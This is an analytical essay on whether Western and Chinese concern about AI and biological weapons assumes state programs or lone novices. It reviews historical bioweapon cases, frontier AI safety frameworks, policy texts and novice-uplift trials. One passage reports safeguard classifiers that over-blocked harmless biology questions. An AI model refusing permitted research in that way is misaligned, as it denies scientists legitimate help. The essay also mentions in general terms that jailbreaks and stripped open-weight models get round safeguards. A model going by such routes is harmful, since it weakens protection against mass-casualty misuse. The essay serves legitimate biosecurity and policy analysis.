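# State programs or lone actors: the assumed attacker in Chinese and Western concern about AI and biological weapons

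## What is a biological weapon, and who has tried to use one?

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism, or a toxin that a living organism produces, combined with a means of spreading it to harm people, animals or crops. Governments have worked on such weapons for more than a century but have very rarely used them. A few private groups and individuals have also tried to make or use them, mostly with little success.

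Advances in artificial intelligence have brought new attention to biological weapons, since a model that helps a biologist with an experiment might also help someone who means harm. Western AI developers mostly worry about an untrained person or a terrorist group. Chinese arms control statements mostly concern what states do, above all the United States, and the US State Department questions whether China has kept its own treaty promises. However, recent Chinese AI safety texts also mention terrorists, and American security texts also mention states. The history of actual attempts does not fully match either view.

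### What the treaty bans

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons. Countries could still develop and stockpile them, and many did, believing that a stockpile would deter others. *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, cites this loophole as one reason for the broader treaty that followed. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It now has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

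Members of the BWC promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons, to destroy any they have or turn them to peaceful use, and not to help anyone else get them. Only states can join, but the treaty reaches private attackers indirectly because Article IV obliges each member to prevent the same activities anywhere on its territory. If a cult grows anthrax in a warehouse, for example, the host government is responsible for stopping it.

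Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, along with equipment for delivering them in a hostile act. The same bacterium can therefore be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a munitions plant, and even the laboratory would break the ban if it held far more than vaccine testing requires. Because the ban depends on purpose rather than a list of agents, it does not go out of date as new pathogens appear. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) points out that a pathogen designed with AI still falls under it if the purpose is hostile.

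Purpose is hard to judge from outside, because developing a vaccine and developing a weapon both require handling the pathogen and understanding how it causes disease. The BWC also does not ban research itself. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, written testimony for the US Congress, recounts that American and Soviet negotiators deleted a research ban and on-site inspection from the British draft. Some defensive work deliberately comes close to what the treaty prohibits. In "threat assessment", scientists explore what a microbe could do as a weapon so that they can prepare countermeasures. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* describes the area between permitted and prohibited activity in this work as gray and wide.

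Glenn Cross and Seth Carus, who have compiled histories of past weapons programs, write in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025) that weapons research is almost indistinguishable from civilian science. They say intelligence agencies have a real chance of detecting only large military efforts, which leave traces such as dedicated units, exercises and written doctrine.

### What counts as a state program

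*Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the US State Department's yearly review of whether countries keep their commitments, gives the US government's working definition of a state biological weapons program. Such a program is an effort, approved by a country's leadership, to obtain, create, alter or keep biological agents for "use or potential use as a weapon". The department expects it to show at least one of several signs: work on agents or dispersal devices as weapons, facilities for producing them, training or plans for their use, or an actual or attempted attack. Because the definition includes "potential use", it covers stockpiles kept purely for retaliation and old arsenals that nobody has destroyed.

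Under the condition about leadership, a government scientist who steals from the laboratory freezer does not count as a state program, and neither does a faction that acts behind its leaders' backs. Cross and Carus mention that the SS pursued offensive biological weapons against Hitler's explicit orders, and that Rhodesia's political leaders went to great lengths to distance themselves from a program in which they were complicit. The definition can also be hard to apply to a current case. The State Department believes that Iran could turn legitimate research into a weapons capability if its leaders demanded it, but does not know whether those leaders have ordered anyone to keep that option open.

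### The Soviet program and the smaller ones

Cross and Carus count about two dozen countries that have had organised biological weapons programs since the start of the twentieth century, with a peak of ten at once in the late 1970s. Most programs were small and short-lived, had fewer than 100 staff, and produced no effective weapon. After the Second World War, intelligence and security services ran most of them and were interested in assassination. Only Japan used biological weapons on a large scale in war, against China, through the army organisation known as Unit 731.

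The Soviet program was much larger. It began in 1928 with naturally occurring pathogens, and around 1972 it entered what Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, calls a second generation, which used genetic engineering. President Nixon had ended the American offensive program in November 1969, but the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its program at the end of 1971 and signed the BWC a few months later. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the expanded program, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some of the factories were kept ready to make thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. Tens of thousands of people worked in the program.

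Zilinskas thinks science funding partly explains why the Soviets did this just as the Americans were getting out. Soviet biologists had fallen behind in modern genetics, and they found they could get money by telling the leadership that the United States was already turning genetics into weapons. Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American threats, and the general in charge of the program probably argued that Nixon's closure of the US program was a sham. US agencies had fed Moscow that story through a double agent until officials in Washington found out and stopped it in 1971. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, thinks these messages made no difference. All of this is partly reconstruction, because the Soviet defence ministry's files remain closed and the scientists who later talked weren't cleared to know about decisions at the top.

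The purpose of the Soviet weapons is much less clear. Their delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so Leitenberg infers that Europe and China would have been the targets. Some defence ministry officials thought the growing nuclear arsenal made biological weapons unnecessary.

The deaths that outsiders can document happened in the Soviet Union. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in the city of Sverdlovsk, and at least 68 people died, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA had asked to look at the evidence, found that explanation plausible and told the US Senate so in 1989. After the Soviet Union fell, Meselson's team got into the city, saw the autopsy material and mapped the victims,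 nearly all of whom had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound. This settled that the anthrax had leaked from the compound, but even with autopsy material, wind records and access to the city, scientists could not agree from the physical evidence whether the work there had been offensive. Meselson estimated that a gram or less had been released, which left room for defensive research. American intelligence analysts insisted that pounds had been released, and a former deputy head of the Soviet program described industrial production at the site.

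President Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992, but Russian officials went back to denying it after Vladimir Putin took office. The State Department assessed in 2025 that Russia had absorbed the Soviet program and never dismantled it.

### A commune, a cult and a set of letters

In September 1984, people began to fall ill with salmonella after eating at restaurants in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon. Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had contaminated salad bars there. Investigators identified more than 750 cases, according to *Intentional Salmonellosis from Salad Bars* (1997). The group had bought land nearby in 1981 and was in a dispute over the city it had founded on it. The contamination was a trial run for keeping local voters at home on election day. Nobody died, and the group was not aiming for mass death.

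The group got away with it for a surprisingly long time. Federal investigators at first blamed the restaurants' food handlers, according to Food Safety News, and the local congressman, Jim Weaver, had to accuse the group himself on the floor of the House. Proof came only after the commune fell apart in 1985 and members began to confess. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997), the medical account of the case, stresses how hard it is to investigate an outbreak caused on purpose.

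The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far larger ambitions and far more money. It had thousands of followers, including trained scientists, and spent about four years in the early 1990s trying to produce and spread anthrax and botulinum toxin. Bleek's *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* calls this the most extensive non-state biological program yet discovered, but it killed no one. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) traces the program's failures, drawing on interviews with former members, some of them on death row. One member fell into a vat of what the cult believed was botulinum toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. The cult did succeed with a chemical weapon, sarin, killing 20 people in attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2011).

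Aum's failure with biological weapons suggests that the barrier is high, because the cult was rich and patient and had its own scientists. But Bleek judged that repeated failure did not deter it. A group that keeps trying may one day get better advice. With so few cases, I doubt that the record alone can decide between these interpretations.

The deadliest of the three cases involved the fewest people. In the weeks after 11 September 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. According to CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), a more effective way of spreading the spores could have made the toll considerably worse. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick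 in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins had died in 2008, before any trial. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence by itself could not establish where the spores came from.

If the official conclusion is right, the case doesn't fit neatly into either category of attacker. The letters were not a state program, because no leader approved them. Ivins acted alone, but he was an expert whose skill, equipment and material came from a government laboratory that existed for lawful defence.

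Several prominent Americans predicted a mass-casualty terrorist attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisits those forecasts about a quarter of a century after Aum. Cross and Carus know of no biological attack since the 2001 letters, though that seems to leave out minor toxin cases such as the ricin letters of 2013. But Jeff Alstott, a former National Security Council official, told the Senate in 2023 that the classified record contained "fairly recent close-ish calls" with non-state actors who wanted to attack on a strategic scale, a claim nobody outside government can check.

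### More attackers, or more capable ones

AI could make this record a poor guide to the future in two ways. It could increase the number of people able to attack, by supplying knowledge that used to take years of training. It could also increase the harm that the most capable attackers can do, by helping people who already have laboratories and expertise make more harmful weapons than they could before.

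Most of the Western discussion concerns people who might gain the ability to carry out a biological attack through AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned the US Senate in July 2023 that AI might soon "greatly widen the range of actors" with the technical ability to carry out a large-scale biological attack. Uplift is the usual term for the ability that an AI system gives a person beyond what other tools, such as a search engine, would give. A model that only repeats what a library already offers gives no uplift, even if its text looks alarming. The person is often a novice, meaning someone with little or no training in biology, although each company and study defines the term differently.

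Very few people want to cause mass death, and very few have the skills, so the overlap is tiny. Uplift for novices matters because a tool that spreads the skills enlarges this overlap, even if it teaches experts nothing. Aum is the natural example, since it had money and determination but its biology kept going wrong. It is unclear whether a good adviser would have rescued its program, because the cult would still have had to do the physical work, and CNAS argues that people often underestimate how hard that is.

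With expert teams, the worry is that AI could extend what they are able to make. CNAS describes a speculative future in which AI helps advanced actors make biological weapons with more precise effects. States have mostly avoided biological weapons because they are unwieldy and could harm their own side, so a weapon without those drawbacks would change states' incentives as well as the damage they could do. The concern is about programs like the Soviet one, which had the staff and factories but struggled to define what its weapons were useful for.

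General descriptions of AI risk often don't distinguish between state programs and lone actors. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classes the danger from biological and similar weapons as deliberate misuse by humans, in which a malicious actor uses AI to attack more efficiently and effectively. That actor could be an individual or a state.

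Cross and Carus doubt that better technology will tempt many states. They observe that the life sciences have advanced enormously without a rise in the number of state programs, because governments lacked a use for the weapons more than the means to make them. This is a fair reading of the past, but it holds for the future only if the weapons stay as clumsy as they have been, which the CNAS scenario puts in doubt. It also applies less to attackers who would welcome an uncontrollable epidemic. Cross and Carus accept that apocalyptic groups might want one, but add that exhaustive searches for such groups today have found none.

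## Whom do Western AI safety frameworks guard against?

The companies that build the most capable AI models have had to decide which of these dangers to test for, and most have published their decisions in frontier frameworks. A frontier framework is a document in which a developer or government states which AI capabilities are dangerous and what must happen when a model reaches them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards.

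For biological risks, developers commonly distinguish between people with modest training who want to make a known weapon and skilled teams who want to make a new one. Governments appear mainly as actors who might steal the model and hardly at all as its users, although for eleven months Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a threshold specifically for state weapons programs.

### Anthropic's science graduate

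Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, describes its assumed attackers in unusual detail. Its lower biological threshold covers AI systems that could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. Anthropic gives the example of an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A software engineer who has never worked in a laboratory would qualify, so the assumed attacker can be a complete novice in biology but must have some technical background.

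Anthropic applies protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) to a model that reaches this threshold. Separate AI models called classifiers screen conversations and block those that look like weapons work, though vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the blocks. It guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without classifiers. These protections are meant to keep "individual users and relatively small teams" from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

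The higher threshold concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist. Anthropic thinks there are perhaps hundreds of such specialists. Anthropic assumes the team has millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top international programs. It says it chose "the sorts of teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors".

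That budget fits Aum Shinrikyo much better than the Soviet program. But it doesn't rule out states, because most of the state programs in Cross and Carus's count were small enough to fit Anthropic's description quite well. The policy doesn't distinguish between a state program and a cult with the same funding and expertise.

### How state programs entered and left the policy

Anthropic used to make that distinction. On 31 March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", according to its online version history (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the threshold and specified that these programs would have relevant expert teams. The help could include designing a new weapon, substantially accelerating existing work, or dramatically reducing technical barriers. Anthropic expected a model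 at this level to need ASL-4 protections, which it had not yet defined.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the word "state" from this threshold. It called the attackers "threat actors", with "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as the example, and required the weapon to threaten damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic changed the wording again in May 2026, to "better track the threat model of concern". The threshold now requires only damage on the scale of COVID-19, but it now counts a model's help only if the model can substitute for scarce experts.

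In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI companies' safety documents at length, objects that the narrower new version leaves out every other way a model might help to produce a novel weapon. The omission matters most for states. A government that already employs its country's best microbiologists has little need for a model that can replace them, and would gain more from one that made their work faster. The 2025 wording covered that acceleration, but the new wording seems not to, unless the model also does something that the government's own specialists cannot.

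Anthropic's policy also addresses state-backed users. It has a separate threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect the balance of power, including weapons development. For AI at that level, the policy recommends that developers show that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's tests for this threshold currently cover only research on AI, so a model that sped up a state's biological work would not trigger it directly.

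### States as thieves

The rules about theft cover governments much more explicitly. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to protect the weights of an ASL-3 model against terrorist organisations, criminal hackers, corporate spies and its own employees. It also covered state-sponsored hackers who use broad methods against many targets at once. It did not cover state hackers who target Anthropic specifically, or about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm.

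In May 2025 Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders (employees who have standing access to the weights or the right to request it) from the attackers it guards against. It argued that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any question, was more likely than theft to make that possible. This makes sense if the assumed attacker is a novice, because an intelligence service that stole a copy would give very few novices access to it.

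The argument gets weaker as models become useful to experts, and Anthropic's recommendations change accordingly. For a model that can replace a world-leading specialist, the 2026 policy recommends roughly level 4 security on a five-level scale from RAND, an American think tank. RAND intended that level to withstand most routine operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, which in practice means leading states. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone, because if one company stopped while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace.

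### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI releases a model that reaches High only after sufficiently minimising the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development as well. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI's leaders, recommends which safeguards to use.

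A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it gives novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. It reaches the Critical level if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help. OpenAI does not say whom the expert works for.

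OpenAI raised the threshold for help to experts when it rewrote the framework in April 2025. In the original version of December 2023, a model that let an expert develop a new threat counted as High. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, and the High level now covers only help to novices. Helping an expert develop a new threat now counts only at the Critical level, and only if the threat is highly dangerous.

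Google DeepMind simplified its levels in a similar way. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, had separate biological levels for amateurs and for experts with a PhD or more. By February 2025 the company had replaced them with a single level, covering a "low-resourced actor" who might cause mass casualties, and in September 2025 it extended this to actors with low to medium resources. Models at this level need safeguards against misuse and better security. Resources are not the same as skill. Ivins would have been an expert under the 2024 framework, but it is less clear how to classify the resources of one scientist with access to an army laboratory.

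Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 put more emphasis on skilled attackers. In one of its scenarios, people of low or moderate skill make known weapons of medium impact. In others, highly skilled people make weapons of high impact, including new ones. Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards one of these outcomes, and it would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled one. Release decisions mattered more for Meta than for its competitors because Meta had built its reputation on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters.

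xAI took a different approach in its risk management framework of August 2025, which had no threshold based on an attacker's skill. The company asked its models a set of forbidden questions, including ones about biological weapons, and aimed for them to answer fewer than one in twenty. This is easier to measure than uplift to an imagined graduate. But the same answer may be worthless to a beginner and useful to a professional, and a count of refusals cannot show which of them the refusals held back.

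### What officials have written

The official texts are vaguer about the attacker than the companies are. Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who do are expected to assess the risk that a model will enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. Under the code, a model can create this risk by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, which is the concern about novices, or by significantly increasing the harm an attack could do, which is closer to the concern about expert teams. The code does not specify whether those actors might be governments.

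The code is more specific about theft. Developers must state which thieves their security can stop, and the list must include insiders and outside attackers who are not states. They have to include state hackers only if they expect attacks from them. This European minimum is close to what Anthropic had already chosen for ASL-3. The code also seems to have influenced how companies organise their own documents. The risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cover the four risks that the code singles out: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

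California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a frontier framework and explain how they deal with catastrophic risk. Such risks include a model giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a biological weapon and so contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The definition does not specify who receives the assistance, so it covers a beginner and a military officer equally.

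The one exception is in the California law, which excludes lawful activity of the US federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. An American weapons program would still be illegal, but a developer need not treat lawful work at a federal biodefence laboratory as a catastrophic risk, even if it is unclear whether the BWC allows that work. A Chinese reader might well notice that the definition mentions no government activity except that of the US, which it exempts.

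The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could open new routes for "malicious actors" to synthesise harmful pathogens. Its main remedy was to require federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, a measure aimed at private buyers. That September, however, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to use an AI verification system to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, which binds governments. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and gave chemical and biological weapons as its first example of the risks the institute should study, but did not say whose weapons it meant.

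### When the safeguards came on

Anthropic was the first of these developers to switch on its stronger biological safeguards, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, though it had not established that the model could help a novice make a weapon. Its policy at the time required it to treat a new model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Opus 4 did so much better on tests than earlier models that Anthropic could "no longer confidently rule out" that it could help people with basic scientific training make one. Anthropic concentrated on biological weapons because it judged that their consequences could be especially severe.

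Weeks later, in June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was concerned about "novice uplift", which would let people with limited scientific knowledge create dangerous weapons. In July OpenAI applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, again as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. In August Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for Google's own weapons threshold.

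So the first round of safeguards was aimed at novices and based more on doubt than on proof. The next round, in June 2026, was partly aimed at experts. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

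The public version of that model, Claude Fable 5, therefore had broader restrictions. SOCRadar, a cybersecurity vendor, wrote that Anthropic had extended its controls beyond a narrow set of questions about biological weapons because it was concerned about well-resourced actors. When a classifier flagged a question, the older Opus 4.8 answered it instead. The broader controls also flagged many harmless biology questions. By August Anthropic had cut the number of blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It continued to block dual-use research, which can serve both peaceful and hostile ends, in areas such as virology and toxicology.

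An expert attacker would be hardest to tell from an ordinary scientist in these areas. Anthropic has responded by offering the same model in two versions. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Preventing misuse of Mythos therefore depends heavily on how well Anthropic checks applicants.

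For most of the safeguards' first year, from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic also did not run its biological classifiers on conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The outlet considered this the most serious disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The company gives contractors access, much as Fort Detrick gave Ivins access to its laboratory. A framework designed to stop strangers on the public website can easily leave out such insiders.

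### What the system cards report

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing their tests and results. In its recent cards, Anthropic is fairly confident that its models can help novices. The Claude Opus 5 card treated that model as able to help with known weapons but not with novel ones. In September 2026 Anthropic went slightly further with Claude Mythos 5.1. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon, a possibility it had guarded against as a precaution in 2025.

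Anthropic is less sure about experts. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialists whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. To test Mythos 5.2, released in November, the company gave teams 16 hours to work with the model on difficult research problems, including one on bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise said they could not have finished in the time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days.

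But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis but kept making subtle errors of judgment, such as overrating how new an idea was. It concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have changed it. The complaint seems justified, because "functionally substitute for" an expert is a much vaguer standard than it looks. These results could describe either a useful assistant with poor judgment or a specialist's replacement that still needs some work.

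### Why novices come first

Anthropic's 2025 policy starts with novices on the grounds that the number of possible attackers is growing and there is no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace. Help from AI makes much less difference to a state program, which already has trained staff. The number of state programs also changes very little, because only governments can start them.

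Developers are also well placed to hinder novices, who are assumed to depend on a product the developer runs. The developer can read their requests, block some of them and close accounts. If the blocks work, a novice has few alternatives beyond a weaker model or an open-weight one. A government can hire scientists or remove the restrictions from an open-weight model, and a rich one can train its own. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its own safeguard tests might be impossible to pass if a developer released a model's weights, since users could probably strip out the protections easily.

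One objection is that developers have ranked attackers by how easily a company can control them, not by how much harm they could do. No novice has come close to the capacity of the Soviet program. Anthropic's policy gives the objection some support. For a model that could replace rare specialists, the company recommends that the whole industry have security able to frustrate well-resourced attackers, but for itself it plans to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3, apply them to more uses, and warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon.

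The criticism that these frameworks focus on novices rather than state programs is only partly fair to the companies. No classifier at Anthropic could have stopped the Soviet program, and a company that put most of its effort into guarding against hypothetical state programs might achieve very little. The criticism is much stronger against anyone who uses the frameworks to judge where the danger lies. Companies wrote them for the parts of the problem that companies can affect, so a threshold for novices is not evidence that novices are the most likely or most dangerous attackers.

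One factual assumption behind the original arrangement, that capable attackers have little to gain from AI, has also become harder to defend. In 2025 Anthropic left targeted state hackers outside its ASL-3 security standard because the models would add little to what those hackers could already do. A year later it believed that an unprotected Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Trials are still needed to show whether AI helps novices or expert teams more.

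The people in the misuse cases that developers have reported don't much resemble the frameworks' novice attacker either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes biological misuse as one of seven categories. The people in the biological cases were scientific researchers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. In one case, someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO.

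These cases are weaker evidence than the headlines suggest. Anthropic claimed only that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, while the Washington Examiner wrote that the researchers had used the models to develop biological weapons. Anthropic's wording could describe a weapons program, or reckless or badly explained research with no hostile purpose. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable and says they are not typical, so they would be unlikely to include a novice whom a classifier stopped at the first question.

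Even so, the researchers used Anthropic models less capable than Fable and Mythos, and they already had the training that novices lack, which makes them closer to Ivins than to the software engineer with a chatbot. Anthropic's thresholds would apply to them in the same way if they worked for a government, because the policy now classifies people by skill and money.

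## Does AI help novices or state programs more?

Researchers have tested novices with and without AI several times and trained biologists a few times, but nobody seems to have published a test of anything like a state program. On a computer, novices with AI do much better on biology problems than those with only a search engine, but in the one large laboratory trial, they didn't finish the work any more often than novices without AI. Trained biologists also plan better with AI and are more likely than novices to notice when it is wrong, but researchers have done little testing of their laboratory work with AI.

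### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, without a teacher or written instructions, to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus.

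Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the three core tasks (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The difference is not statistically significant, so the trial found no uplift on its main measure.

The partial results look somewhat better for AI. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing the main result, so it deserves less weight.

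The trial was also too small to provide strong evidence against a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial is still good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, though those models are now far behind the best ones.

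The participants' task was easier than a real attacker's in some ways, since the laboratory and materials were provided and they had nothing to hide. It was harder in other ways, because they could not ask another person for help, study at home, or continue past eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

Their records also suggest why AI didn't help more. The models often got technical details wrong, and beginners have no good way to tell. Participants who used AI heavily did no better on the cell task than those who used it lightly. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which makes sense if beginners struggle most with seeing what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think less of its help, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

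### Answering questions and writing plans

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer. They gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% for people with only the internet and just over 17% for people who also had AI, a little more than a threefold gain. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds.

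AI made no measurable difference on one of the eight sets, a long virology design task on which participants scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for this task, so much of AI's benefit on the other sets may have come from help with finding and digesting the literature. However, the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions. Of the participants with AI, 90% showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

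In Amazon's study *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The biological part involved 139 people who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a biology degree. Each played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. One group planned with only the internet, another planned with an unreleased AI model, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones AI had influenced.

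The biological plans showed no material uplift, and AI had a weaker effect on them than on plans for any other type of weapon. Only the radiological plans met the researchers' standard, which required AI to raise grades by at least a tenth of the scale, and by a statistically significant amount, for both new and revised plans. A modest improvement would therefore have failed. Graders judged the instruction in 19% of the AI-assisted biological plans to be at expert level, so good explanations apparently did not produce good plans. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are educated guesses about what would have worked.

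The AI developer Reflection describes a smaller planning trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices used either Beam, Reflection's new model, or Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but acknowledged that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, and that the results were not statistically significant. A trial that weak cannot show that a model is harmless. Reflection designed it mainly to find out whether Beam would add to the help that people could already get from Kimi. That is a reasonable question to ask before a release, but it leaves open how much help Kimi gives.

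### What a virology exam measures

Much of the alarm about AI and biology comes from models' exam scores. The best-known exam, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), asks how to solve problems that come up in laboratory work. To get a question right, a person or model must pick every correct statement from a list. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties and that the leading model in the original test scored 43.8%. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached 58% by September 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

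The VCT shows that a model has the knowledge to diagnose laboratory problems, but a beginner would still have to describe the problem properly, recognise a good answer and carry it out by hand. Zhang and colleagues gave the test to their novices, who scored 5% without AI and 28% with it. The score with AI was slightly above the virologists' but well below o3's own. The novices would probably have done better by copying the model's answers.

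Participants in the Cambridge laboratory could use o3, which had outscored nearly all the virologists on a written exam, but it did not help more beginners complete the core laboratory tasks. I think this is the strongest reason not to use exam scores to measure the danger from novices.

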